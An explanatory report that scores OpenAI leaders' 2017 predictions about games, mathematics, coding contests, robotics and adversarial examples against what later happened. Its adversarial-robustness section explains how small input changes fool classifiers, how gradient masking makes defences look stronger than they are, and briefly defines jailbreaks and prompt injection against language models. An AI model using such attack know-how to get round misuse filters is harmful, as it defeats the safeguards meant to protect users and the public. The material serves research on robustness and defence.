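# Overconfident predictions by AI lab leaders and their effect on strategy and safety work

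## What OpenAI's leaders predicted in 2017 and how such predictions are judged

Leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have often predicted that a hard technical problem would be solved by a date in the near future. These predictions have covered robotics, mathematics, AI safety, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Some came true more or less on time and others missed by years. The predictions matter because companies raise money, hire researchers and plan safety work based partly on expectations about what AI will be able to do and when.

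An unusually detailed early record comes from OpenAI, now best known for ChatGPT. In mid-2017 it was a nonprofit about a year and a half old, with 55 staff and 600 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the computing in AI research. It depended on donors, above all its co-chair, Elon Musk, who put $38 million into its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In November 2017 Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash, according to notes by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that the company published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

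### The July 2017 memo

On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, sent Musk and Brockman an email titled "The business of building AGI". He argued that neural networks, one of the oldest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had only lacked fast enough computers. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. Hardware speed therefore determined which breakthroughs were possible, and he expected it to rise tenfold each year for the next four to five years. He conceded that several key ideas for AGI were still missing, including how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another, but he thought researchers would find them if they had enough hardware.

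Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He also wanted 200 staff by January 2020 and, if possible, exclusive access to a new chip design. Most of this would take a lot of capital, and he proposed that the three of them discuss where to find it.

OpenAI (2024) published the memo on 13 December 2024, in a timeline of emails titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk was suing the company over its shift towards profit, and OpenAI chose the emails to show that he had once wanted the same thing. It also redacted the end of the memo, which may contain further predictions. The lawsuit ended in May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had filed too late and the judge dismissed his claims.

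Counted from the date of the email, the predictions in the visible part fell due as follows.

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets them wrong) | End of August 2017 | Missed |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Met in May 2026, nearly six years late |
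| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | Met in mid-2026, about six years late |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Met in November 2022, over two years late |
| Hardware for deep learning becomes ten times faster each year | July 2021 to July 2022 | Missed |
| "An actual chance" that an overnight experiment produces AGI, given the right algorithm | July 2021 at the earliest | Too vague to score |
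| Researchers find that algorithm after two to four further years | July 2023 to July 2025 | No generally accepted AGI by July 2025 |
| AGI needs less than $10 billion in hardware | None | Leading companies have since spent far more |

### A game bot that came a month late

The prediction that came closest to success was in an earlier email, a progress update that Sutskever sent to Musk and Brockman on 12 June 2017. He promised that OpenAI would "solve" the one-on-one version of Dota 2 within a month. Dota 2 is a team video game, usually five against five, but some tournaments include one-on-one matches.

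Judging by the dates in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the promise was bold. In early June the bot had only just beaten a tester rated 1,500, a level that 85% of players reach. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500, which only one player in 10,000 reaches. On the day of the memo, when the month ran out, Sutskever reported that the bot had beaten OpenAI's best test player, but that people could still beat it by playing strangely. It began beating top professionals on 7 August. On 11 August, 30 days after the deadline, it beat Dendi, a former world champion, on stage at the game's main tournament, and OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that beats the world's best at one-on-one play.

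Whether this counts as solving the game depends on the standard. At the same tournament, OpenAI let visitors try to beat the bot any way they liked, and in more than 1,000 games the visitors found three kinds of exploit that worked reliably. In one, the player got dozens of computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until the bot's tower fell. If the promise meant beating the best players, which is still a fair reading, Sutskever was wrong by a month.

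The result quickly affected strategy. That night Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that it was time for the next step and called the win "the triggering event". Six weeks of negotiation over a for-profit company followed.

### When AI solved an open theorem

Strictly speaking, an unproven theorem is a conjecture. In 1996, 21 years before the memo, a computer program called EQP proved the conjecture that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, which had been open since the 1930s. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, classes EQP with the brute-force programs that searched faster than people but produced no new ideas. Sutskever almost certainly didn't mean that kind of proof, since it already existed when he made the prediction. A better case for an early date is 2021, when researchers used machine learning to find counterexamples to conjectures in graph theory. Here too,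 in Liu's account, the model searched a narrow space that people had fixed in advance, and a program scored each attempt.

The next candidate is a problem by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand open problems. In early January 2026, two AI systems, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, together produced a computer-checked proof for number 728 on the standard list. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously and for which nobody could find an earlier human solution. The last condition matters because earlier solutions can be overlooked. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), one of the same amateurs announced a solution to problem 333 on Christmas Day 2025 and learned within hours that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

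Problem 728 was solved five and a half years after the deadline, but Liu calls it minor. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao has warned that many of the easier Erdős problems went unsolved for decades only because nobody had seriously tried them. If "long-standing" means that a problem had resisted real effort, the fairer date is 20 May 2026.

On that day OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*, as *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction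 draws on algebraic number theory, a field that few had thought relevant. Outside mathematicians checked it, and one of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

That puts the delay at five years and ten months. If only a proof of a famous conjecture counts, and not a disproof, the delay grows to six years and four months, because the relevant result is then the Riemann hypothesis. Liu records that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of it on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude and released as a formalization in the proof checker Lean.

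Sutskever predicted only that AI would solve one such problem, which is much easier than solving them regularly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested how regularly AI models could solve open problems, using 68 chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

### Programming contests and chatbots

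Sutskever set a higher bar for programming contests, which he expected AIs to win "consistently". In 2024, four years after the deadline, OpenAI's system still ranked in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. A year later it came sixth, behind five of 330 human contestants. It first achieved a winning score at a major contest in September 2025, when it solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams. The Decoder (2025) reports that this would have earned first place. Google's entry solved 10, equivalent to second place, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

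One win does not show consistency, and in the same year a human programmer had beaten OpenAI's model at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes how OpenAI won both divisions at AtCoder in early July 2026, even though the organisers had picked a problem for one of them that should have favoured people. In the other division it scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human. At the IOI in August, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran a specialised model under the contestants' time limits and scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human. The IOI's organisers did not supervise that run, and OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder event, but results this lopsided across different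 kinds of contest justify the word "consistently". The results came six years later than predicted, almost to the day in AtCoder's case.

During the AtCoder final, an OpenAI researcher said the system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

The arrival of "convincing" chatbots is harder to date, because the word sets no threshold. In December 2018, almost halfway through the three years, Sam Altman, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote to Musk that he hoped to have "a good dialogue bot" the following year. A generous judge might accept GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI opened to selected developers in June 2020, a month before the deadline. It wrote fluently but was not built for conversation. The safer date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT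 and gave the public a chatbot that could answer sensibly on most subjects. By that measure, the prediction came true two years and four months late. Sutskever had also said that no chatbot should pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. That part of the prediction was correct up to July 2020.

### Calibration and overconfidence

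The usual standard for judging a set of forecasts is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. If someone gives an 80% chance to each of 50 events, about 40 should happen. If only 25 do, that person is overconfident. Predicting an earlier date than the results support is also overconfidence.

Sutskever wrote that OpenAI "will" solve adversarial examples, that the four three-year predictions "should" come true, and that AGI had "an actual chance", but he gave no percentages. If "should" meant 80%, about three of the four would be expected to come true by July 2020, and arguably none did. If the four were independent, the probability of missing all of them would have been 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Even at 50% each, it would have been only about 6%.

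The four predictions were not independent, however, because they all rested on the same expectation of much faster hardware. A single error could therefore make all of them wrong. If they could only be right or wrong together, the probability of four misses at 80% confidence would be 20%, which is unremarkable. The size and direction of the errors are better evidence of overconfidence. Every date was too early, and the predictions about contests and theorems took about nine years to come true, rather than the three Sutskever had allowed. In his favour, AI has since done three of the four things he listed.

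The AGI prediction can't be scored this way, because "an actual chance" could mean 2% or 40%, and it applied only "given the right algorithm". Musk's best-known forecast about OpenAI was also conditional. In December 2018 he put its probability of being relevant beside Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind at 0%, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI created a for-profit arm three months later and went on to raise billions, so the forecast no longer applied and nobody can mark it right or wrong.

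### Forecasts, targets and appeals for money

Calibration is a test for forecasts, which state what the speaker expects to happen and can be scored against the outcome. A target is a date or result that an organisation aims for, whether or not it expects to succeed. A team may sensibly choose a target that it will probably miss, because the attempt speeds up the work. A claim made to win funding should be judged by whether the speaker believed it and whether the donor understood how uncertain it was.

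The July 2017 memo may have been a forecast, a set of targets and a pitch at once. Sutskever gave reasons for his dates and admitted that some ideas were still missing and that a bot had exploitable weaknesses, which suggests he was forecasting sincerely. The August deadline for adversarial examples appeared under "Progress this week" and concerned OpenAI's own project, so it could equally have been a target. The predictions may also have been meant to persuade, since they came just before a request for thousands of GPUs and one of the memo's two readers was OpenAI's main donor.

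Brockman met Musk the next day and reported that Musk "said do what we need to do" about GPUs. The predictions may not have prompted that answer, since Musk had already written in June that computing power should not be a constraint, and the Dota bot was visibly improving every week.

The evidence that predictions helped with other donors is stronger. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that, based on OpenAI's fundraising conversations, he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years. Those people, he said, had some appetite for donating and a very large one for investing. In private notes from the previous November, he also guessed that two technical milestones, a robot hand and a bot for the five-player game, would leave OpenAI in a "totally diff world" for fundraising, when it needed up to $150 million for 2018. An early date was therefore more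 useful to Brockman and Sutskever than a late one, though none of this suggests that they doubted their own dates.

### Why famous predictions are a poor sample

The publicly known predictions of AI leaders are a selective sample of what they have said. Some are public because a party to a lawsuit found them useful. Others became famous because they failed badly, while sober or accurate statements from the same people went unnoticed. For example, a collection of notorious misses would leave out the February 2016 email in which Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing, and that a field-altering result would be harder, riskier and slower to achieve than an ordinary one. Tao's wiki on AI and the Erdős problems includes a warning about the opposite bias: people rarely report failures, so the known successes are weak evidence of how often the tools work.

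The table scores every prediction in the memo that has a date, which helps avoid picking only the worst ones. This method can't produce a success rate for AI leaders in general, because nobody has a full list of their predictions.

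## The prediction that adversarial examples would be solved by August 2017

The last readable item in the July 2017 memo was about adversarial examples. Sutskever reported that OpenAI's defence against them was starting to work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. On the next line he predicted success within 50 days: "We will completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August."

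Sutskever knew the problem well. He co-authored *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name.

The memo does not describe the defence, and no later email in the timeline that OpenAI released mentions it. The redacted end of the memo, which directly follows the prediction, may contain more detail. Without a name or description, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI ever published the defence. A lack of papers would prove little, since Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that "we don't encourage paper writing".

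### How a tiny change can fool a classifier

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers that record brightness. Call the list x and its correct label y. A classifier f turns the list into a label. An adversarial example adds a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th number, and ε is the largest change allowed. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and a common limit for small colour images is 8/255, about 3% of the range. The limit roughly ensures that a person would still see the same object.

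*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is that neural networks behave much like weighted sums of their inputs. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, with a total above zero meaning "cat" and a total below zero meaning "dog". A photo of a cat scores 0.5. Changing one number by 8/255 lowers the score by at most 0.0003. But if all 3,072 numbers change by that amount in the direction that lowers the score, it falls by 0.96, to −0.46, and the classifier labels the photo "dog". Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by less than 0.02.

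Real networks are more complicated, but they fail in a similar way. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs by an average of about 0.65% of the brightness range. AlexNet, an influential network that Sutskever had helped to build, labelled every altered photograph shown in their paper as an ostrich. On handwritten digits, tailored changes cut a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got half of them right. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the flaw was not limited to one network.

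### The best defence in mid-2017

The approach that has lasted best appeared in June 2017, the month before the memo. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated defence as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

In the formula, θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, L for the size of its error, and E for the average over the training images. Adversarial training has two steps. In the inner step, an attack searches for the permitted change that makes the error as large as possible. In the outer step, training adjusts the weights to make that worst error small.

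If the attack always found the true maximum and the error was still near zero, no permitted change could fool the network on those images. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking several small steps, each in a direction that increased the error. Their guarantee therefore depended on how close the attack came to the true maximum, although they gave evidence that other attacks of the same general kind would not do much better.

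The network did well on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where it still got 89.3% right under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour pictures in ten categories such as trucks and aeroplanes, it got only 45.8%. The defence also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 results "far from satisfactory", but they also wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach". Researchers outside OpenAI therefore shared Sutskever's optimism, although Mądry and colleagues set no date.

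ImageNet was harder still, because it has much larger pictures and many more categories. Earlier researchers had struggled to make adversarial training work at that scale. A defence that worked on ImageNet in July 2017 would have been well ahead of anything published.

### Why a weak test makes a defence look strong

Two months before the memo, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had shown in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* how misleading early results in this field could be. They examined ten methods from seven recent papers for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. One method caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored it. When they designed the attack to evade that method, every attempt succeeded, and the average change to the image only had to be 10% larger. Five of the ten methods gave no extra protection against such tailored attacks, three gave a little,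 and two helped only on simple datasets.

A forecast could have started from that record. If none of ten defences has held up, a standard rule of thumb for small samples (add one success and one failure to the count) gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%. The sample was small and covered only detectors, and OpenAI's defence may not have been a detector. Still, "completely" solving the problem is much harder than holding up in one test, so a sensible probability for the end of August was probably well below 8%.

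Gradient masking is a subtler way that a defence can be overrated. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each brightness value changed slightly. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the weakness. For example, if a defence rounds every brightness value before it reaches the network, a very slight change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attack then has no direction to follow and fails. Harmful changes still exist, but the test no longer finds them, so the defence gets a high score.

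Two checks can reveal a faulty attack. An attacker who may alter a picture without limit should always succeed, since they could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If the attack sometimes fails even then, it is faulty and its results are weak evidence about the defence. Random guessing also should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based search has missed.

### The defences that broke after the deadline

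Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (February 2018) that nobody had yet found a complete solution to adversarial examples. They had tested nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference in the field. Researchers had submitted these papers in autumn 2017, so they are a fair sample of the best work at the time of Sutskever's deadline.

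Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for attackers. Two of the seven had claimed to protect ImageNet classifiers, as OpenAI's defence was supposed to do, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% for both. The two that did not mask gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it, which kept 15% under a tighter limit on the attacker. Athalye and colleagues left out two other defences that came with mathematical proofs. They also pointed out that an attacker needs to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

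Defences kept failing even as testing improved. The share of new defences that their inventors tested with tailored attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they picked from recent leading conferences. They needed no new technical tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. Many inventors had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it properly to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and did not argue that the ideas were worthless. In all but one case, the inventors accepted that the attacks worked.

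### How far defences had come by 2026

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, tests them with a standard set of attacks and corrects its scores when someone finds a stronger attack. The figures below are from its CIFAR-10 list as of April 2026, with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. Some of these models had extra training data, so not all of the improvement comes from better methods.

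| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust model from 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Most robust model from 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Most robust model from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Most robust model from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is real progress, but it has slowed. Accuracy under attack rose by 15 points in the first two years, 7 in the next two and less than 5 in the two after that. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked the 2024 model first. That model misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked pictures, on a dataset where ordinary classifiers were close to perfect accuracy by 2019.

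A perfect score may be too high a standard. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the 2024 model, estimated that people would also level off at about 90%, because some permitted changes make a tiny picture look like something else. The best model is still about 16 points below that.

Weak tests still make some defences look more robust than they are. The model in second place first scored 75.28%, which would have put it at the top, but a stronger attack cut its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still used the higher figure in July 2026. Further down the list, two defences that passed peer review at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 score less than 0.3%.

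Bunzel compiled results for 30 defended models on ImageNet, the dataset in the memo. On average, the models classified 73.1% of unaltered pictures correctly and 46.7% of pictures under attack, even though the attacker could change each value by only half as much as in the CIFAR-10 tests. Their accuracy on unaltered pictures was on average 8.5 points lower than that of undefended models of the same design. A company that uses these defences therefore has to accept more everyday mistakes for partial protection against one type of attack.

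Mathematical proofs of robustness don't depend on how strong the test attacks are, but they have so far reduced accuracy even more. One model on the CIFAR-10 list has a mathematical guarantee for 32% of the test pictures, and it classifies only 45% correctly when nobody attacks it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees with practical protection and the ability to scale to large models.

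### Language models and misuse filters

Most research on adversarial inputs has since moved from image classifiers to language models, where the problem takes two main forms. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer tried to prevent. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else.

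Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these problems are harder than the old one, which they call a "toy" problem that is itself still largely unsolved. With images, researchers can limit the attacker to small changes and count the wrong labels, but with text they usually allow any input and have no formal definition of a harmful answer. They often use another language model to judge the answers, but that judge makes mistakes and an attacker may be able to fool it too. Skilled people still find many of the strongest attacks by hand, so a developer can't rely on one standard automated test. Many companies also update their models without notice, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat a test.

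Carlini, a co-author of that paper, has drawn the same lesson from the field's history. In remarks that Willison (2024) quoted, he said researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial machine learning and still had great difficulty finding defences that worked, even though the goal was as simple as labelling a picture correctly.

OpenAI's position has changed a great deal since 2017. When it wrote about the security of its Atlas web browser in December 2025, the company compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It described a continuing effort to find new attacks and train against them. Prompt injection is a different problem from misclassified photographs, so this statement does not retract the 2017 prediction, but it suggests that the company now treats adversarial inputs as a risk to reduce and does not expect a final fix. Partial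 defences can still be worthwhile, because misuse takes more time and resources when a system stops most attempts.

The lack of a reliable defence can also affect when companies release their products. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until its misuse filters improve. He also delayed the company's next training run. He wrote that whether someone can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with development.

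A misuse filter is typically also a classifier, sorting requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable, and some users try to cause misclassifications. A stricter filter stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work, much as adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The pause therefore shows that Anthropic was not satisfied with its filters, but not which kind of error was the main concern. Safety may not have been the only consideration. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community at the time, and that its shares jumped on the news.

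### Whether the prediction changed anything

No email in OpenAI's timeline connects the prediction to a decision. Brockman met Musk the day after the memo, and his notes cover the Dota event, GPUs, a possible merger with a chip company and OpenAI's legal structure. The visible parts of the notes don't mention adversarial examples. In January 2018, Brockman reviewed OpenAI's achievements for Musk and named the Dota bot as its major demonstration, but he didn't include a defence against adversarial examples.

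In December 2018, 16 months after the deadline, Altman told Musk in an email that OpenAI's new work on unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from data without labels, might lead to systems that "never make an image classification mistake a human wouldn't". Such a system would have few adversarial examples, if any, so Altman was still hoping for something close to a solution. His email gave no date for this and did not mention the earlier defence.

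OpenAI's publications also suggest that it had not nearly solved the problem. On 17 July 2017, five days after the memo, it published a blog post by Anish Athalye, later the lead author of the ICLR study, about printed pictures that fooled a classifier from many distances and angles. This was a stronger attack, and it appeared when the company was supposedly weeks from a complete defence. In August 2019 OpenAI published a way to measure how well a defence handles types of attack not seen in training, which would have had little purpose if the problem had been solved. In January 2025 its researchers reported that letting its reasoning models think for longer made many attacks less likely to succeed, though some still worked. The first author, Wojciech Zaremba, had also worked on the 2013 paper with Sutskever.

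It is unclear whether the prediction led OpenAI to neglect adversarial examples. Leaders who think a safety problem is seven weeks from a solution have little reason to hire people for it, and OpenAI published far less on robust image classification than university groups did. But this could have other causes. OpenAI did not encourage papers on any subject, and the company was shifting its focus to games and language. Ian Goodfellow, a former OpenAI employee and one of the best-known researchers on adversarial examples, was also at Google by January 2018. Staffing or budget records from late 2017 could show whether the prediction played a part, but the released emails contain nothing so specific.

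There is also a good argument against reading much strategy into the line. It was a sub-point in a weekly progress list, below news about the Dota bot and the robot hand, and none of the memo's requests depended on a defence against adversarial examples. People write such updates quickly, for colleagues who know the context, and Sutskever used "solve" loosely, as in his promise about Dota 2. "Completely solve" may have meant that ImageNet classifiers would withstand the attacks in common use that summer, which the team could conceivably have achieved.

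But he did write "completely", and Musk, who did not specialise in the field, had no obvious way to know whether he meant a narrower claim.

The prediction is more useful as evidence of how an expert can misread an early result. Nobody has confirmed what happened, but the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's defence scored well against the attacks the team had tried, and Sutskever expected the remaining gap to close as quickly as the first part had. The seven ICLR defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had also produced encouraging scores for their inventors, and the conference's reviewers had accepted the papers describing them.

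## The prediction that robotics would be solved by 2020

In the July 2017 memo, Sutskever wrote that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years, by July 2020, which was a longer deadline than the one for adversarial examples. He didn't define "solved", but he had described the goal in an early interview, the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*. He wanted robots that could clean a room or cook a meal in any house, and he said that making them work in any house was the hard part.

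OpenAI's best-known robotics project had a much narrower goal. From May 2017, a team under Wojciech Zaremba tried to get a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, because OpenAI believed that such dexterity would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots.

### Three deadlines

Emails that OpenAI released contain two more target dates for the same robot hand. On 12 June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that within six months the hand would do at least one of three tricks: solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen, or rotate Chinese exercise balls in its palm. In December 2018, a year after that deadline, Altman wrote that OpenAI planned to demonstrate all three in the first quarter of 2019. He expected the hand to learn new tasks very fast.

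| Statement | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, June 2017: at least one of the three tricks | 12 December 2017 | Cube solved on 15 October 2019, 22 months late |
| Sutskever, July 2017: robotics "completely solved" | 12 July 2020 | Missed |
| Altman, December 2018: demonstrations of all three tricks | 31 March 2019 | Cube six and a half months late, with no pen or balls in the announcement |

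The first trick took 28 months instead of the promised six. Altman's timeline slipped from three and a half months to ten, but it was more a target than a forecast because his email described a plan, whereas Sutskever had written "we will accomplish".

The timeline in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) probably explains much of the error. A simulated hand solved the cube in July 2017, the month of the memo. A year later, the physical hand could only turn a block. Sutskever made his predictions while the work in simulation was going very well, but getting the physical hand to work turned out to be much harder.

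### How OpenAI trained the hand

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, described the version that turned a block. About 12 times a second, a neural network chose how far to move each joint. Its reward at each step was

r = d(before) − d(after),

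where d is the angle between the block's orientation and the target. The network also gained 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block.

This kind of learning takes far more practice than a physical hand can provide, so the network practised only in simulation, where it gained about two years of experience per hour. But the simulation was only roughly accurate. For example, it treated the fingers and the block as rigid and turned the joints directly, while in the real hand tendons move them. A network that depends on such details fails when they change.

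The team's remedy was domain randomisation, which means varying the simulation so widely that the real world resembles one more variation. Between practice rounds, the software changed the weight of objects by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%. It also varied gravity, lighting and camera positions, and added delays and small random pushes. The network had a memory, so it could adapt to the conditions it met. After the block had been handled for five seconds, the researchers could tell in 80% of cases from the network's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

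With randomisation, the network needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took three years without it. But randomisation was essential on the real hand, where a network trained without it managed a median of zero rotations in a row, compared with 13 for the fully randomised version.

### Contact, wear and missing data

In simulation, the same network typically reached 50 rotations, the maximum in the test. In ten attempts on the real hand, it reached between 1 and 50.

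Much of the difference between simulation and reality comes from contact, since small details of friction and shape decide whether an object turns or slips. In tests with a robot hand, an object's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulation left out. With a ball, the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row. The team didn't use the touch sensors in the hand's fingertips because their readings were too hard to simulate.

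The hand also kept breaking, and repairs often changed how it behaved. When OpenAI later reran the 2018 network on its updated equipment, the median fell from 13 rotations to 2. Better parts reduced breakages, and the finger tendons eventually lasted five to ten times longer.

Practising on real robot hands would have avoided the errors of simulation, but physical trials are slow and expensive. There was also no record of hand movements on anything like the scale of the existing text that language models learn from.

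### The Rubik's cube result

For the cube, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the randomisation. Training started in a single simulated world. The software then repeatedly picked one property, such as the size of the cube, set it to the edge of its current range and measured the network's performance. It widened the range if the score was above an upper threshold and narrowed it if the score was below a lower one, so training got harder only as the network improved. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth. Over several months, on 64 GPUs and 920 other machines, the network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

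The team tested each version ten times.

| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Success, 15 face turns | Success, 26 face turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual randomisation, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic randomisation, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic randomisation, several months | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Same network as above | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

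The last column shows the hardest case, since no scramble needs more than 26 turns and almost all need fewer. The 20% success rate is based on only ten attempts, two of which succeeded, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

The 26-turn test took 43 steps, because the hand also had to flip the whole cube 17 times. If every step were equally reliable, a 20% success rate would mean that each step succeeded about 96.3% of the time (0.963⁴³ ≈ 0.2), or failed about once in 27 attempts. To succeed 99% of the time, the hand could fail only once in about 4,300 steps. A robot can therefore give an impressive demonstration even if it fails more than a hundred times too often to be a useful product.

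### What the hand did not solve

An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, calculated the moves instead of the neural network, and the hand carried them out. *Cube Controversy* records that critics objected to this and to the sensors inside the cube. Even for the camera-only tests, the team had to cut a corner off each face's centre sticker so that the software could detect how far the face had turned.

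Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticizes the field's claims, called OpenAI's announcement misleading, and Sutskever complained of "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but disliked its "weapons-grade" publicity.

The critics had a point about the headline, although OpenAI's announcement did name the algorithm and give the success rates. The handling was still an achievement, because the network had never practised on a physical cube, yet it could turn one even when the researchers tied fingers together or put a rubber glove on the hand. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told MIT Technology Review, in *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, that she had been "kind of amazed" by the earlier block work.

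Sutskever's June 2017 promise was about dexterity, so it can fairly be counted as kept, though 22 months late. But OpenAI was far from having "completely solved" robotics. Nine months before the deadline for that, it had one robotic hand in a purpose-built cage that could handle one kind of puzzle and failed the hardest version four times out of five.

### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI decided to stop robotics research in October 2020, three months after the deadline. The news came out in July 2021, after Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*

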